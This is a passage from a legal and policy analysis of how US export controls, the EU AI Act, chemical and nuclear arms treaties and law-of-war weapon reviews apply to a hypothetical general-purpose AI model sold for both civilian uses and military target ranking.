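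The choice matters because the releases apply to parts and software, not to technology. The test for technology is whether it is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the hypothetical example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Production methods A, B and C together reach only 399 MHz, so none of them is required. If the manufacturer adds D and E and the product reaches 400 MHz, D and E are required, while A, B and C remain uncontrolled.

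Brockmann applies the same reasoning to the stages of building an AI system. Basic machine-learning algorithms are like A, B and C. They have so many applications that they would rarely meet the test, even where the finished model did. Training data also starts out with many possible uses, but people then structure, label, reduce and augment it, and each step adds to what Brockmann calls "a growing degree of intentionality". For example, aerial photographs could train models for many purposes, but drawing a box around every missile launcher narrows that range and gives an inspector labels to examine.

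An inspector would find no such boxes for an off-the-shelf model like M. It can go into a sensitive military system even if its training data contains no trace of military intent.

The 400 MHz example creates a problem for the off-the-shelf case. A, B and C are uncontrolled because they fall short of the threshold. Their use in other products doesn't matter, since BIS says that different products may share required technology. If M could already do what a controlled targeting program does without extra training, there would be no D or E to control, and a strict official could argue that the general model itself was responsible for the controlled performance. That argument becomes stronger as general models improve. It is weaker for now because no list sets a figure for how well software must rank targets, and because the word "peculiarly" suggests that a skill that also serves every other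 use would not count.

A model designed for military use can still go unlisted, because "specially designed" and "required" both refer to a listed item or function. SALUTE, the Korean defence model, has an obvious military purpose, but answering questions about doctrine may not match any entry.

### Published weights and hosted models

Technology that meets every test can still fall outside the rules if it is public. Wassenaar's standards generally exempt information in the public domain, basic scientific research and software that anyone can buy at retail without restriction. The EAR likewise exclude published technology and software, an exception that Harvard Law Review connects to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. If M's maker posted the weights for anyone to download, they would probably stop being subject to the EAR, and the EAR's catch-all controls, which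 cover only items subject to the regulations, would no longer apply.

Oddly, a developer that sells to anyone who pays comes closer to qualifying for the retail exemption than one that vets its customers and restricts what they may do.

M's maker could also keep the weights at home and let foreign customers send prompts over the internet, so that they receive answers but never the model itself. Harvard Law Review argues that this is probably not an export under the current EAR, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations and has written that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The Commerce Department took a broader view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners off two of its models. The control list also has no entry for model weights today. A Biden-era rule would have added one, but BIS never enforced it and formally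 rescinded it in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

M's answers have to be assessed separately from M itself. In tests described in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the Law Reform Institute and an ITAR specialist asked public models from four leading US developers about several kinds of listed weapons. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data. M might therefore be free to export even though some of its answers were not, and no stage of M's design would show which ones.

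### Rules about the buyer

If a model isn't on a control list, the buyer usually matters more than the design. The main American catch-all rule for military buyers is section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It applies when an exporter knows that an item is going, even partly, to a military end use or a military end user in certain countries.

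"Military end use" and "military end user" are both broad terms. Military end use includes building an item into a weapon and anything that "supports or contributes to" the operation, repair or production of military items. Military end users include the armed services, the national police, many intelligence agencies and any company whose work is meant to support a military end use. M's awkward convoy sale is an easy case under this rule because the buyer is an army, and the rule treats planning convoys the same as ranking targets.

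The rule's scope depends on the country, according to BIS's overview of the end-use controls. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item subject to the EAR, and the policy is to refuse licences except for some food and medicine. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only items on a special list, with a presumption of refusal.

That list is short and rather old-fashioned. CustomsMobile's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User*, in a copy current to August 2026, includes depleted uranium, hydraulic fluids, cameras, lasers and some drones. It has no entry for general AI models. The closest entry is for software that generates source code automatically, which M can do, but it seems to cover only software specially designed for real-time processing equipment.

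So this rule would require a licence to sell M to the Russian army but not to the Chinese army. Other controls could still apply to the Chinese sale. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR if it is for military intelligence in China and several other countries, which might well include a unit that ranks targets from sensor reports. BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for a named item or customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, often before issuing a public rule.

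This depends on what the exporter knows about the customer, not on why anyone made M. An importer can easily supply a plausible story, as the chlorine shipments to Sudan show.

### Helping a foreign army adapt a model

Under ITAR, an American company must also get State Department approval to help foreigners design, modify, operate or use a listed defence article, to supply them with controlled technical data, or to train foreign forces, which includes giving military advice (eCFR, *Defense service*).

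Suppose the company behind M is American and the army is foreign. If the company only sells M, the EAR governs the sale. If its engineers also connect M to the army's listed fire-control system, they are helping to modify a defence article, which is a defence service even if M is EAR99 and the engineers use only its public manual. Brown University's *Defense Services* similarly warns its professors that public-domain information can become part of a defence service when somebody uses it to train a foreign military unit. Publishing M's weights would not exempt the engineers' work.

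The convoy sale is less clear. An ordinary supply truck may not be a listed article, so helping the army tune M to plan routes might fall outside the part of the definition about articles. But if the engineers teach officers how to move supplies under fire, they come close to military training and advice, which the definition covers even when no listed article is involved.

Export controls may not cover some help with target ranking. In 2024 the State Department proposed extending the definition of a defence service to intelligence-related assistance that is not directly related to a defence article, because it considered such help just as important as the equipment. The definition in force in June 2026 did not include that change. An engineer who teaches a foreign intelligence office to sort reports with M on ordinary computers could therefore still argue that no defence article is involved.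 The training part of the definition might still apply if the office belongs to the armed forces.

This rule depends on what work is done and for whom. That suits foundation models, because they usually become tied to combat during integration. But the rule applies only while the maker is involved. If an army has good engineers who can do the same work, there is no service to license.

### Classifying M

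The table gives the likely answer under American law for three versions of M. BIS and the State Department have published no ruling on a case like M, so each answer comes from applying the definitions.

| | M as sold | M fine-tuned on labelled targeting data | The fine-tuned version inside a fire-control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely status | Unlisted (EAR99) | Probably listed | On the Munitions List |
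| Mainly turns on | Properties, then the buyer | Properties, with intent as evidence | What the whole system does |
| Where intent matters | Only if M runs with listed equipment | Whether a civilian use was also in view | Nowhere |
| Where the buyer matters | Decides whether a licence is needed | Affects whether officials grant one | Affects whether officials grant one |

M as sold matches no list entry, so the hospital can have it, and so can most armies. If the army runs M on a listed targeting system, the broad "for use in or with" test covers it, but the development records release it. This is the only case in which the maker's intent decides the outcome for the plain model, and the maker will nearly always avoid control if it kept those records.

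In the second version, suppose the company takes 50,000 sensor reports in which officers have marked launchers, radars and command posts, and trains M to put the most important first. BIS notes that modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, so the company can't rely on the history of the original M. The new records show a military purpose, and the labelled reports gave the model its ranking ability. Wassenaar's wording makes the answer clearer, because "specially designed or modified" covers fine-tuning directly. A company could be free to export the original M but need a licence for the labelled reports, just as D and E need one when A, B and C don't.

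A second customer could change this answer. If the company also developed the same version for a disaster agency that wants to find damaged vehicles, and documented that at the time, it could claim the mixed-use release. It would have to show a real civilian use, not just rename the product, but a determined company could arrange one.

Software can also fall outside the Munitions List because no entry matches it. A model that ranks targets on a laptop, connected to no weapon, may not be for use with any listed article. The list does cover some intelligence-analytics software, but the limits of that coverage are unclear. After a 2014 rewrite, the State Department (2026) realised that exporters might read the new wording as excluding software that was supposed to stay on the list. It temporarily modified the text to prevent that reading, and in August 2026 it was still extending the modification.

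The third version is the simplest. The Munitions List explicitly includes fire-control systems, which aim weapons, so exporting this one needs a licence whatever M's maker intended. The original M stays unlisted, and the company can go on selling it to hospitals.

The three answers are reasonably consistent, and relabelling doesn't change them. They don't cover the sale that worries people most, which is the sale of the original M, without fine-tuning, for ranking targets. That model is either unlisted or caught by the controls and then released from them, so its maker needs a licence only if a catch-all control applies to the buyer.

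### Brockmann's proposals

Brockmann proposes four changes. Governments could declare which end uses of AI should trigger controls, with the strictest treatment for uses such as fully autonomous weapons. They could publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models count as "required" or "specially designed". They could add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the Wassenaar or EU lists, with technical parameters that would make data and models easier to classify. And they could extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and customers, including cases where a buyer might use a model to commit grave violations of human rights or the laws of war.

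Guidance would help most with the fine-tuned version of M, where the exporter now has to guess. New list entries would cover specialised products but not the original M, unless an entry were broad enough to disrupt ordinary trade in AI. Only the changes to end-use controls would affect the third sale. Those changes require governments to decide which military uses of AI are too dangerous to license, a decision they have avoided. After years of discussion there is no agreed standard, and it is still in dispute whether software that selects targets or advises commanders is too dangerous to license.

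Enforcement would be difficult too. Customs officers can inspect a crate of drones, but a model usually crosses the border as a file transfer they don't see. Brockmann writes that authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits with digital forensics, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters.

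## How does the EU AI Act treat a model with no single purpose?

American export officials look for a maker's intent in its development records, while the European Union's AI Act relies more on what the maker tells its customers. The Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applications. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose.

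Article 3(12) of the Act, which the European Commission reproduces online in *Article 3*, defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider means it to have, including the setting and circumstances of use. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Officials find the purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A private motive that appears in none of these doesn't count. If customers predictably use the system for something else, that is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition falls outside the intended purpose.

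### A brain recorder that was not a medical device

The idea comes from product-safety law. The EU's old directive on medical devices covered equipment and software "intended by the manufacturer" for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, as quoted in the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017).

In 2012 the Court held that a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The case concerned ActiveTwo, a machine made by the Dutch company BioSemi that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) explains that scientists used it to study cognition and that BioSemi had not designed it for diagnosis or treatment. Brain Products, another company, took BioSemi to court. The Court ruled against Brain Products even though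 the directive's list of purposes included the "investigation of a physiological process", which is literally what ActiveTwo did.

The ruling leaves a gap, since a hospital could buy the same machine and use it on patients. The Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, had suggested a limit. According to William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*, he thought that a product which by its nature serves only medical purposes is a medical device, whatever the manufacturer calls it. That limit would cover a mislabelled pacemaker but could not cover M, because nothing about M is exclusively medical or exclusively military.

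The Court applied the same reasoning to software in 2017. Taylor Wessing (2018) reports that a program counts as a medical device if it gives doctors information that helps them detect drug interactions or excessive doses, but that use in a medical setting alone doesn't make it one. So M probably doesn't become a medical device when a hospital uses it to summarise notes, but an integrator that sells M as a dose checker has probably made a medical device.

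A more recent case concerned blank identification wristbands for hospital patients. The manufacturer argued that they made patients safer. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device* explains that the Court was not persuaded, because a product must also perform a medical function or be capable of performing one. A manufacturer's statement can therefore keep a product out of the medical rules, but it can't bring one in by itself. A general model such as M can perform so many functions that it would nearly always meet the added condition, so whether the rules apply would depend on the manufacturer's statement.

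### Separate rules for models

The first draft of the AI Act did not cover general-purpose models. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, lawmakers added rules for them after generative AI spread. The draft sorted systems by use, which doesn't work for a model with no particular use, so lawmakers wrote a separate chapter for such models.

Whether the chapter covers a model depends on what the model can do. A general-purpose model is one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, no matter how its provider sells it. The Act defines intended purpose only for systems, so strictly speaking M, as a model, doesn't have one.

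Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, set out four duties for the provider of such a model:

- It must document how it trained and tested the model.
- It must give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply with the Act.
- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
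- It must publish a summary of the training content.

Providers that release a model's weights under an open licence are mostly exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not cover the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by the computing power used in training. Their providers must also run adversarial tests, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

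The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks and usage policy, but the provider's duties don't depend on what it writes there. Calling M a hospital tool would therefore not reduce its maker's duties.

### What a chatbot is for

Intended purpose matters again once somebody builds the model into a system. If the company sells M with a chat window, it is selling what the Act calls a general-purpose AI system, and someone has to decide what that system is for.

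CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes how providers and regulators might disagree about whether a high-risk use is intended. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, thinks a provider could argue that it never designed its system for a high-risk use, and that failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Regulators might answer that a provider whose usage policy allows a high-risk use has accepted it as part of the product.

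The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treats a system's purpose as including high-risk uses, especially feasible and foreseeable ones, if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it. Ruling out those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) concludes from the draft's examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk rules broadly.

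DLA Piper (2026), in its advice on the same draft, tells clients that the user of a multi-purpose system defines its intended purpose by choosing the task. M's manual describes its use only as "analysing and writing text". Under the Commission's approach, the chat version is therefore high-risk even when a hospital wants only summaries, because another customer could use it to screen job applicants. On DLA Piper's view, M would not be high-risk until a customer did that. Two careful officials could reach opposite answers about an ordinary sale, which fails the first test of coherence.

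The Commission's approach also fits poorly with the definition of misuse. A foreseeable use that the provider didn't intend is supposed to fall outside the intended purpose, but for a general system the draft counts foreseeability as a reason to include it. The draft guidelines treat M as high-risk because its maker had no particular use in mind, which is nearly the reverse of American export law, where the maker can escape control by proving the same thing.

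EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. They will not bind the courts even after adoption.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under *Article 25* of the Act, a customer or anyone else who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, with all the duties that follow. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it has to give the new provider technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing.

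This suits foundation models better than a rule that fixes the purpose at the first sale, because it makes whoever chose the risky use responsible. But it can also make someone responsible for a use they don't know about. If the manual had ruled out recruitment and a clerk in the hospital's personnel office began sorting job applications with M anyway, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system without its managers knowing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry called the provision a potential "massive time bomb" for this reason.

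M's maker can more easily avoid having to help the new provider, because the duty doesn't apply to an original provider that clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. A prohibition in the terms may therefore excuse the company from helping a customer who ignored it, even if it fails to keep the system out of the high-risk class. Some providers had begun to add such prohibitions before the Commission published its draft. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may deal with the clerk's case.

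### What the military exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*).

Earlier versions of the Act relied on design intent. The Commission's original proposal excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a critique by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). The final text drops the word "developed". The Act now covers a system built for a weapons laboratory if somebody sells it to schools, and exempts a system built for schools in so far as an army uses it for military work. The words "in so far" in the final text allow officials to treat two uses of the same system differently.

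The exclusion refers to AI systems but not models. The duties for models have their own chapter, and *Top 10 impacts EU AI Act obligations general purpose models* cites the Act's preamble on the need to distinguish models from systems. Read literally, the exclusion doesn't affect the model duties. This makes little difference for M, because M is also on sale to hospitals and its maker owes those duties anyway.

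The Act is hardest to apply to a company that sells a general model only to European armies, as SALUTE's makers might. A regulator who demanded a public summary of the training data would have the stronger argument on the Act's wording. The company could reply that Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, and that it would be strange to exempt a targeting system but make the supplier of its language model publish such a summary. A defence ministry that trains a model and keeps it is less likely to be subject to the model duties, because they generally begin when a provider supplies a model commercially.

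### M in the hospital, the army and the police

Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, explains how the exclusion should work. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as articles do. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives the full text, which addresses each of the following cases.

The Act covers a system sold for both military and civilian purposes, so a company that sells M to both the hospital and the army must meet the Act's requirements for it. The Act does not cover the army's military use of M, so the army can still use it to rank targets.

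A company could sell the army a separate product with the same weights, under another name and a contract limited to defence. That product might qualify for the Act's exemption for exclusively military systems, but it would lose the exemption as soon as anyone used it for civilian work. Claude Gov would have this problem in Europe if Anthropic sold it to civilian ministries as well as armies.

Suppose the army fine-tunes M on sensor reports, builds a system that ranks vehicles by threat, and lends it to the police for a month. Even temporary use for law enforcement brings the system under the Act, and the police, as its users, must make sure it complies.

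In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argued that regulators who first see a military system when it enters civilian life cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. He said the training reports could be classified, and nobody would have put the system through the Act's checks.

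It may also be unclear whether the police are doing national security work. In 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group La Quadrature du Net, the Court of Justice described national security as protection against threats that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Ordinary serious crime is a matter of public security, which EU law covers. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), points out that developers can't apply this distinction when they put a system on the market, because it depends on how grave and immediate a threat is. Police who borrowed the system might be outside the Act if they were looking for a bomb-maker, but would be covered by it if they were looking for drug dealers.

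Suppose an army officer pastes forty sensor reports into M's public website and has M rank them. A civilian system that an army uses for military purposes, with or without changes, is outside the Act for that use, so EU law would regulate M more strictly when it ranks job applicants than when it ranks targets. The company still has its usual duties for the commercial service, but the Act doesn't require it to detect or stop the officer's use.

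The convoy sale covers uses both inside and outside the Act. Planning a delivery of ammunition is a military purpose, which the Act excludes, but if the same officer plans a delivery of food to flood victims, the purpose is humanitarian, which Recital 24 lists among the uses inside the Act. Being covered would make little practical difference, because route planning of this kind is unlikely to be high-risk.

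### The argument over the exclusion

Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the exemption leaves military AI largely unregulated while the line between civilian and military AI is blurring. He also said the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, which is slightly too strong because Recital 24 covers mixed purposes. However, the recital mostly settles who must comply and offers no safeguards for the military side. One of Besliu's examples is IndraMind, a product from the Spanish company Indra that is meant for both defence operations and civil infrastructure.

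While the Act was still a draft, ECNL objected that "military purposes" was undefined. It asked, for instance, whether face recognition on a peacekeeping mission would count. It also argued that nobody can say in advance that a technology is only for national security. It gave the example of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally made for that purpose but that police forces allegedly used too, with human rights abuses in many countries.

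Defenders of the exclusion reply that regulating defence is not the EU's responsibility. Recital 24 relies on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and describes international law as the better framework for lethal force. In Besliu's article, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify said that procurement, certification and operational standards already bind defence systems in practice. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubted that this would be enough for systems that keep changing.

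The treaty argument is strong for an army's own decisions about how to fight, but weaker for the private companies that supply it. ECNL argued that the Act sets basic product standards, such as accuracy and security, and leaves defence policy alone. Vogiatzoglou adds that the Court's 2020 ruling confined the national security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas Article 2(3) applies whatever type of entity is involved. A future judgment could therefore narrow Article 2(3). But the 2020 case was about governments that placed obligations on private companies, so the ruling may not apply to a company that only sells software to an army.

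Vogiatzoglou also doubts that the exclusion will change much in practice. A supplier to both markets would have to maintain one version that complies with the Act and another that doesn't, and the second may not be worth the cost. In that case most European armies that buy general models would get the civilian version.

### What applies in December 2026

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

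| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Definitions, the military exclusion and the original bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| New bans on sexual images of people without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
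| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

As of December 2026, the main rules for M's maker are the model duties, which don't depend on purpose. The hospital's clerk would not yet turn the hospital into a provider. Police who borrowed the army's system would have to follow data protection law and the Act's bans, but not its high-risk duties. Where one company makes both the model and the system, as with M's chat version, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises both.

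The bans that took effect on 2 December treat intent differently from the rest of the Act. A provider breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden images, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or capabilities and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A company that sells a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it never meant the tool for this. A user breaks the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The same regulation gave intent more weight elsewhere. An AI component in a product now counts as having a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

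Lawmakers could write a similar test for systems that rank people as targets, covering foreseeable results as well as declared purposes. The test could not go into the current AI Act, because Article 2(3) would exclude the military uses the test was meant to cover.

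## How do weapons treaties and the laws of war handle things with peaceful and military uses?

The EU left military AI largely to international law, which has dealt for decades with dangerous things that also have peaceful uses. Arms-control treaties limit what a country may hold, and inspectors check its stocks. The laws of war limit what an army may use and what it may attack, and each army mostly checks its own compliance.

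### Chlorine by the tonne

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a drum of chlorine counts as a chemical weapon depends on the holder's purpose and on the type and quantity held. In the OPCW's official text, Article II applies this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, to every toxic chemical. The International Committee of the Red Cross lists industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against poisons among the permitted purposes. An army may also keep toxic chemicals for uses that don't involve poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel. Because the rule doesn't depend on a list of banned substances, it would also cover newly invented poisons.

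Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention classifies toxic chemicals, which can have many uses, by the holder's purpose. It classifies hardware with only one use by design intent, so a shell counts as a chemical weapon if somebody "specifically designed" it to kill or injure by releasing a toxic chemical.

The words about quantity give inspectors something to measure. Suppose a waterworks serves 100,000 people who each use 200 litres a day, and adds two grams of chlorine to every thousand litres. It needs 40 kg a day, or about 15 tonnes a year. A manager with three tonnes in store has an ordinary reserve, while one with 300 tonnes has a twenty-year supply. An inspector can reject the second manager's claim that the chlorine is all for treating water, even without knowing his intentions.

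*Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains how three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine which facilities inspectors verify. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, and a plant has to be declared only if it makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year.

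Chlorine is on none of the schedules, so nobody counts it routinely. The barrels that apparently fell near the Sudanese refinery were probably a small share of the country's water-treatment supplies, so a check on quantity could easily have missed them. Such checks are much better at exposing a stockpile than a small diversion.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear safeguards depend even more on counting. Most countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from their reactors and laboratories to bombs. Its inspectors plan around a "significant quantity", which the agency defines as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out (quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies).

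The IAEA (2022) sets a "significant quantity" at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). For less enriched uranium, such as ordinary reactor fuel, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, since a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. A significant quantity is the size of loss that inspectors should be able to notice. The James Martin Center notes that it is commonly mistaken for the minimum amount a bomb needs. Inspectors aim to detect a missing significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, and of reactor fuel within about a year.

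The plant's operator records what comes in and goes out, and inspectors measure what is there and compare it with the records. If a large plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing without inspectors detecting it. The IAEA therefore adds cameras and seals, and checks the inventory more often.

Inspectors using this method check whether the nuclear material is still there, so they don't need to settle why a country built its reactor. Purpose does matter in one case, because a country may ask to take material out of safeguards for a military use other than a bomb, such as a submarine's reactor.

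### What weights lack

Counting works because of some ordinary facts about chlorine and plutonium, and M's weights share few of them.

| Condition | Chlorine or plutonium | M's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Military use needs a different amount or type | Often: a huge stock, or highly enriched uranium | One copy serves a hospital or an army |
| Taking some leaves less behind | Yes, so the accounts stop matching | No, the original stays complete |
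| Making more takes a visible plant | Yes | True of training a leading model, not of copying one |
| Instruments can identify it | Yes | They can match an exact copy, but fine-tuning changes the numbers |
| A treaty lets inspectors in | Yes, though not everywhere | No |

Copying is the most serious problem. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the vault holds less than the records show, but if a thief copies M, an inspector still finds every file in place. If M has 100 billion weights of one byte each, it takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

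Measuring how heavily a customer uses M wouldn't help much either. A hospital that summarises thousands of notes a day needs more computing than an army that ranks forty targets an hour, so the hospital would look more suspicious.

The Convention's test of type works better here than its test of quantity. The version of M that its maker fine-tuned on labelled sensor reports has few peaceful uses, so holding it is hard to explain, somewhat like holding sarin. But an inspector would find nothing similar in the original M. Access might be the easiest of these conditions to change, because governments could agree on it, but inspectors would still face the others.

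### How an army reviews a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of the law of war that also apply in peacetime. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so an army that buys a product off the shelf can't leave that judgment to the seller.

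Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. A rifle passes, even though a soldier could use one to murder a prisoner. A rocket too inaccurate to aim at a military target fails because its normal use would be indiscriminate.

This is a kind of intent rule, but it depends on the intent of the state that plans to use the weapon. That works better for M, because the army knows it bought M to rank targets, even though the manual says "analysing and writing text". The drawback is that the same government states the expected use, carries out the review and usually keeps the result to itself. The Protocol doesn't require it to publish anything.

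### When a thing becomes a target

Article 52(2) of the same Protocol allows an army to attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

Nature is the closest of the four criteria to design intent, and covers things like tanks and fortresses. A hill or a mountain pass can qualify by location. Purpose means the enemy's planned use, as with a cruise ship that a navy is about to turn into a troop carrier. Use means current use, as when soldiers fire from a school. Any one of the four is enough, so a peaceful design doesn't protect a building. If there is doubt about whether a school or a house has a military use, Article 52(3) presumes that it doesn't.

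M's list is useful only if it follows these tests, so a report that a building was a barracks three years ago is not enough. The rule also applies to the computers that run M. A data centre that runs M for both the hospital and the army may be a lawful target because of the army's use, although the attacker would still have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military gain. If the army keeps a second copy of M elsewhere, destroying the data centre might bring no definite military advantage.

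### The Pentagon's rule on autonomy

The United States has not joined the Protocol, but it has its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cites. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December there was no public sign of a new version.

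The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" on its own after somebody has switched it on. It defines a semi-autonomous system as one that "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on capability and the second on intent, so a drone whose software could select its own targets fits both if the army intends to have an operator select them.

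The directive mostly decides this by intent. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military fields them. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers any system without a mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously. This exemption is harder to abuse because the directive, unlike a vendor's label, also binds the user. Commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemption.

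Some defensive weapons are exempt too, such as a supervised system that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the need is urgent. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

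The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international discussions have still not produced an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

### Is a ranked list a weapon?

M's third sale falls somewhere between a weapon and the advice that directs it. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Article 36 refers to weapons, means and methods of warfare, but the Protocol doesn't define any of these terms.

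In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC takes the broad view that legal reviews should cover both AI built into weapons, which it treats as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how soldiers use weapons, which it treats as a method of warfare. It also wants reviews of military decision-making systems that affect how weapons are used. Under that test, M's target ranking needs a review even if M runs on an ordinary laptop.

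The main argument for this view is that M can start choosing where bombs might fall without changing the bombs themselves, which a state may have reviewed decades ago. Wen Zhou of the ICRC and Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy, a law-of-war institute, add a concern about the officer, warning in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) that such systems can erode human judgement, with serious legal and humanitarian risks.

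The officer who decides on a strike may have little time. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the system the Pentagon used against Iran supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is an average of about 21 targets an hour. Many people shared the work, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on one target, but it does make it less reassuring that an officer decides.

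The opposite argument is that nearly everything a headquarters uses affects how it employs weapons, including maps, weather forecasts and ammunition spreadsheets. If all of these needed legal review, lawyers would have little time left to review weapons. Commanders also have an existing duty to verify each target before an attack, whatever tool suggested it. This objection is reasonable against a rule covering anything that influences the use of weapons, but weaker when a tool names particular buildings to strike.

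State practice gives the ICRC limited support. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* notes that neither Israel nor the United States has joined the Protocol, and that the United States reviews new weapons anyway but Israel has not adopted the practice. The article also mentions the right to life as a possible basis for reviews, because the UN Human Rights Committee has linked the two. The American reviews that the directive requires cover weapon systems, so they don't clearly extend to a separate program that only gives advice.

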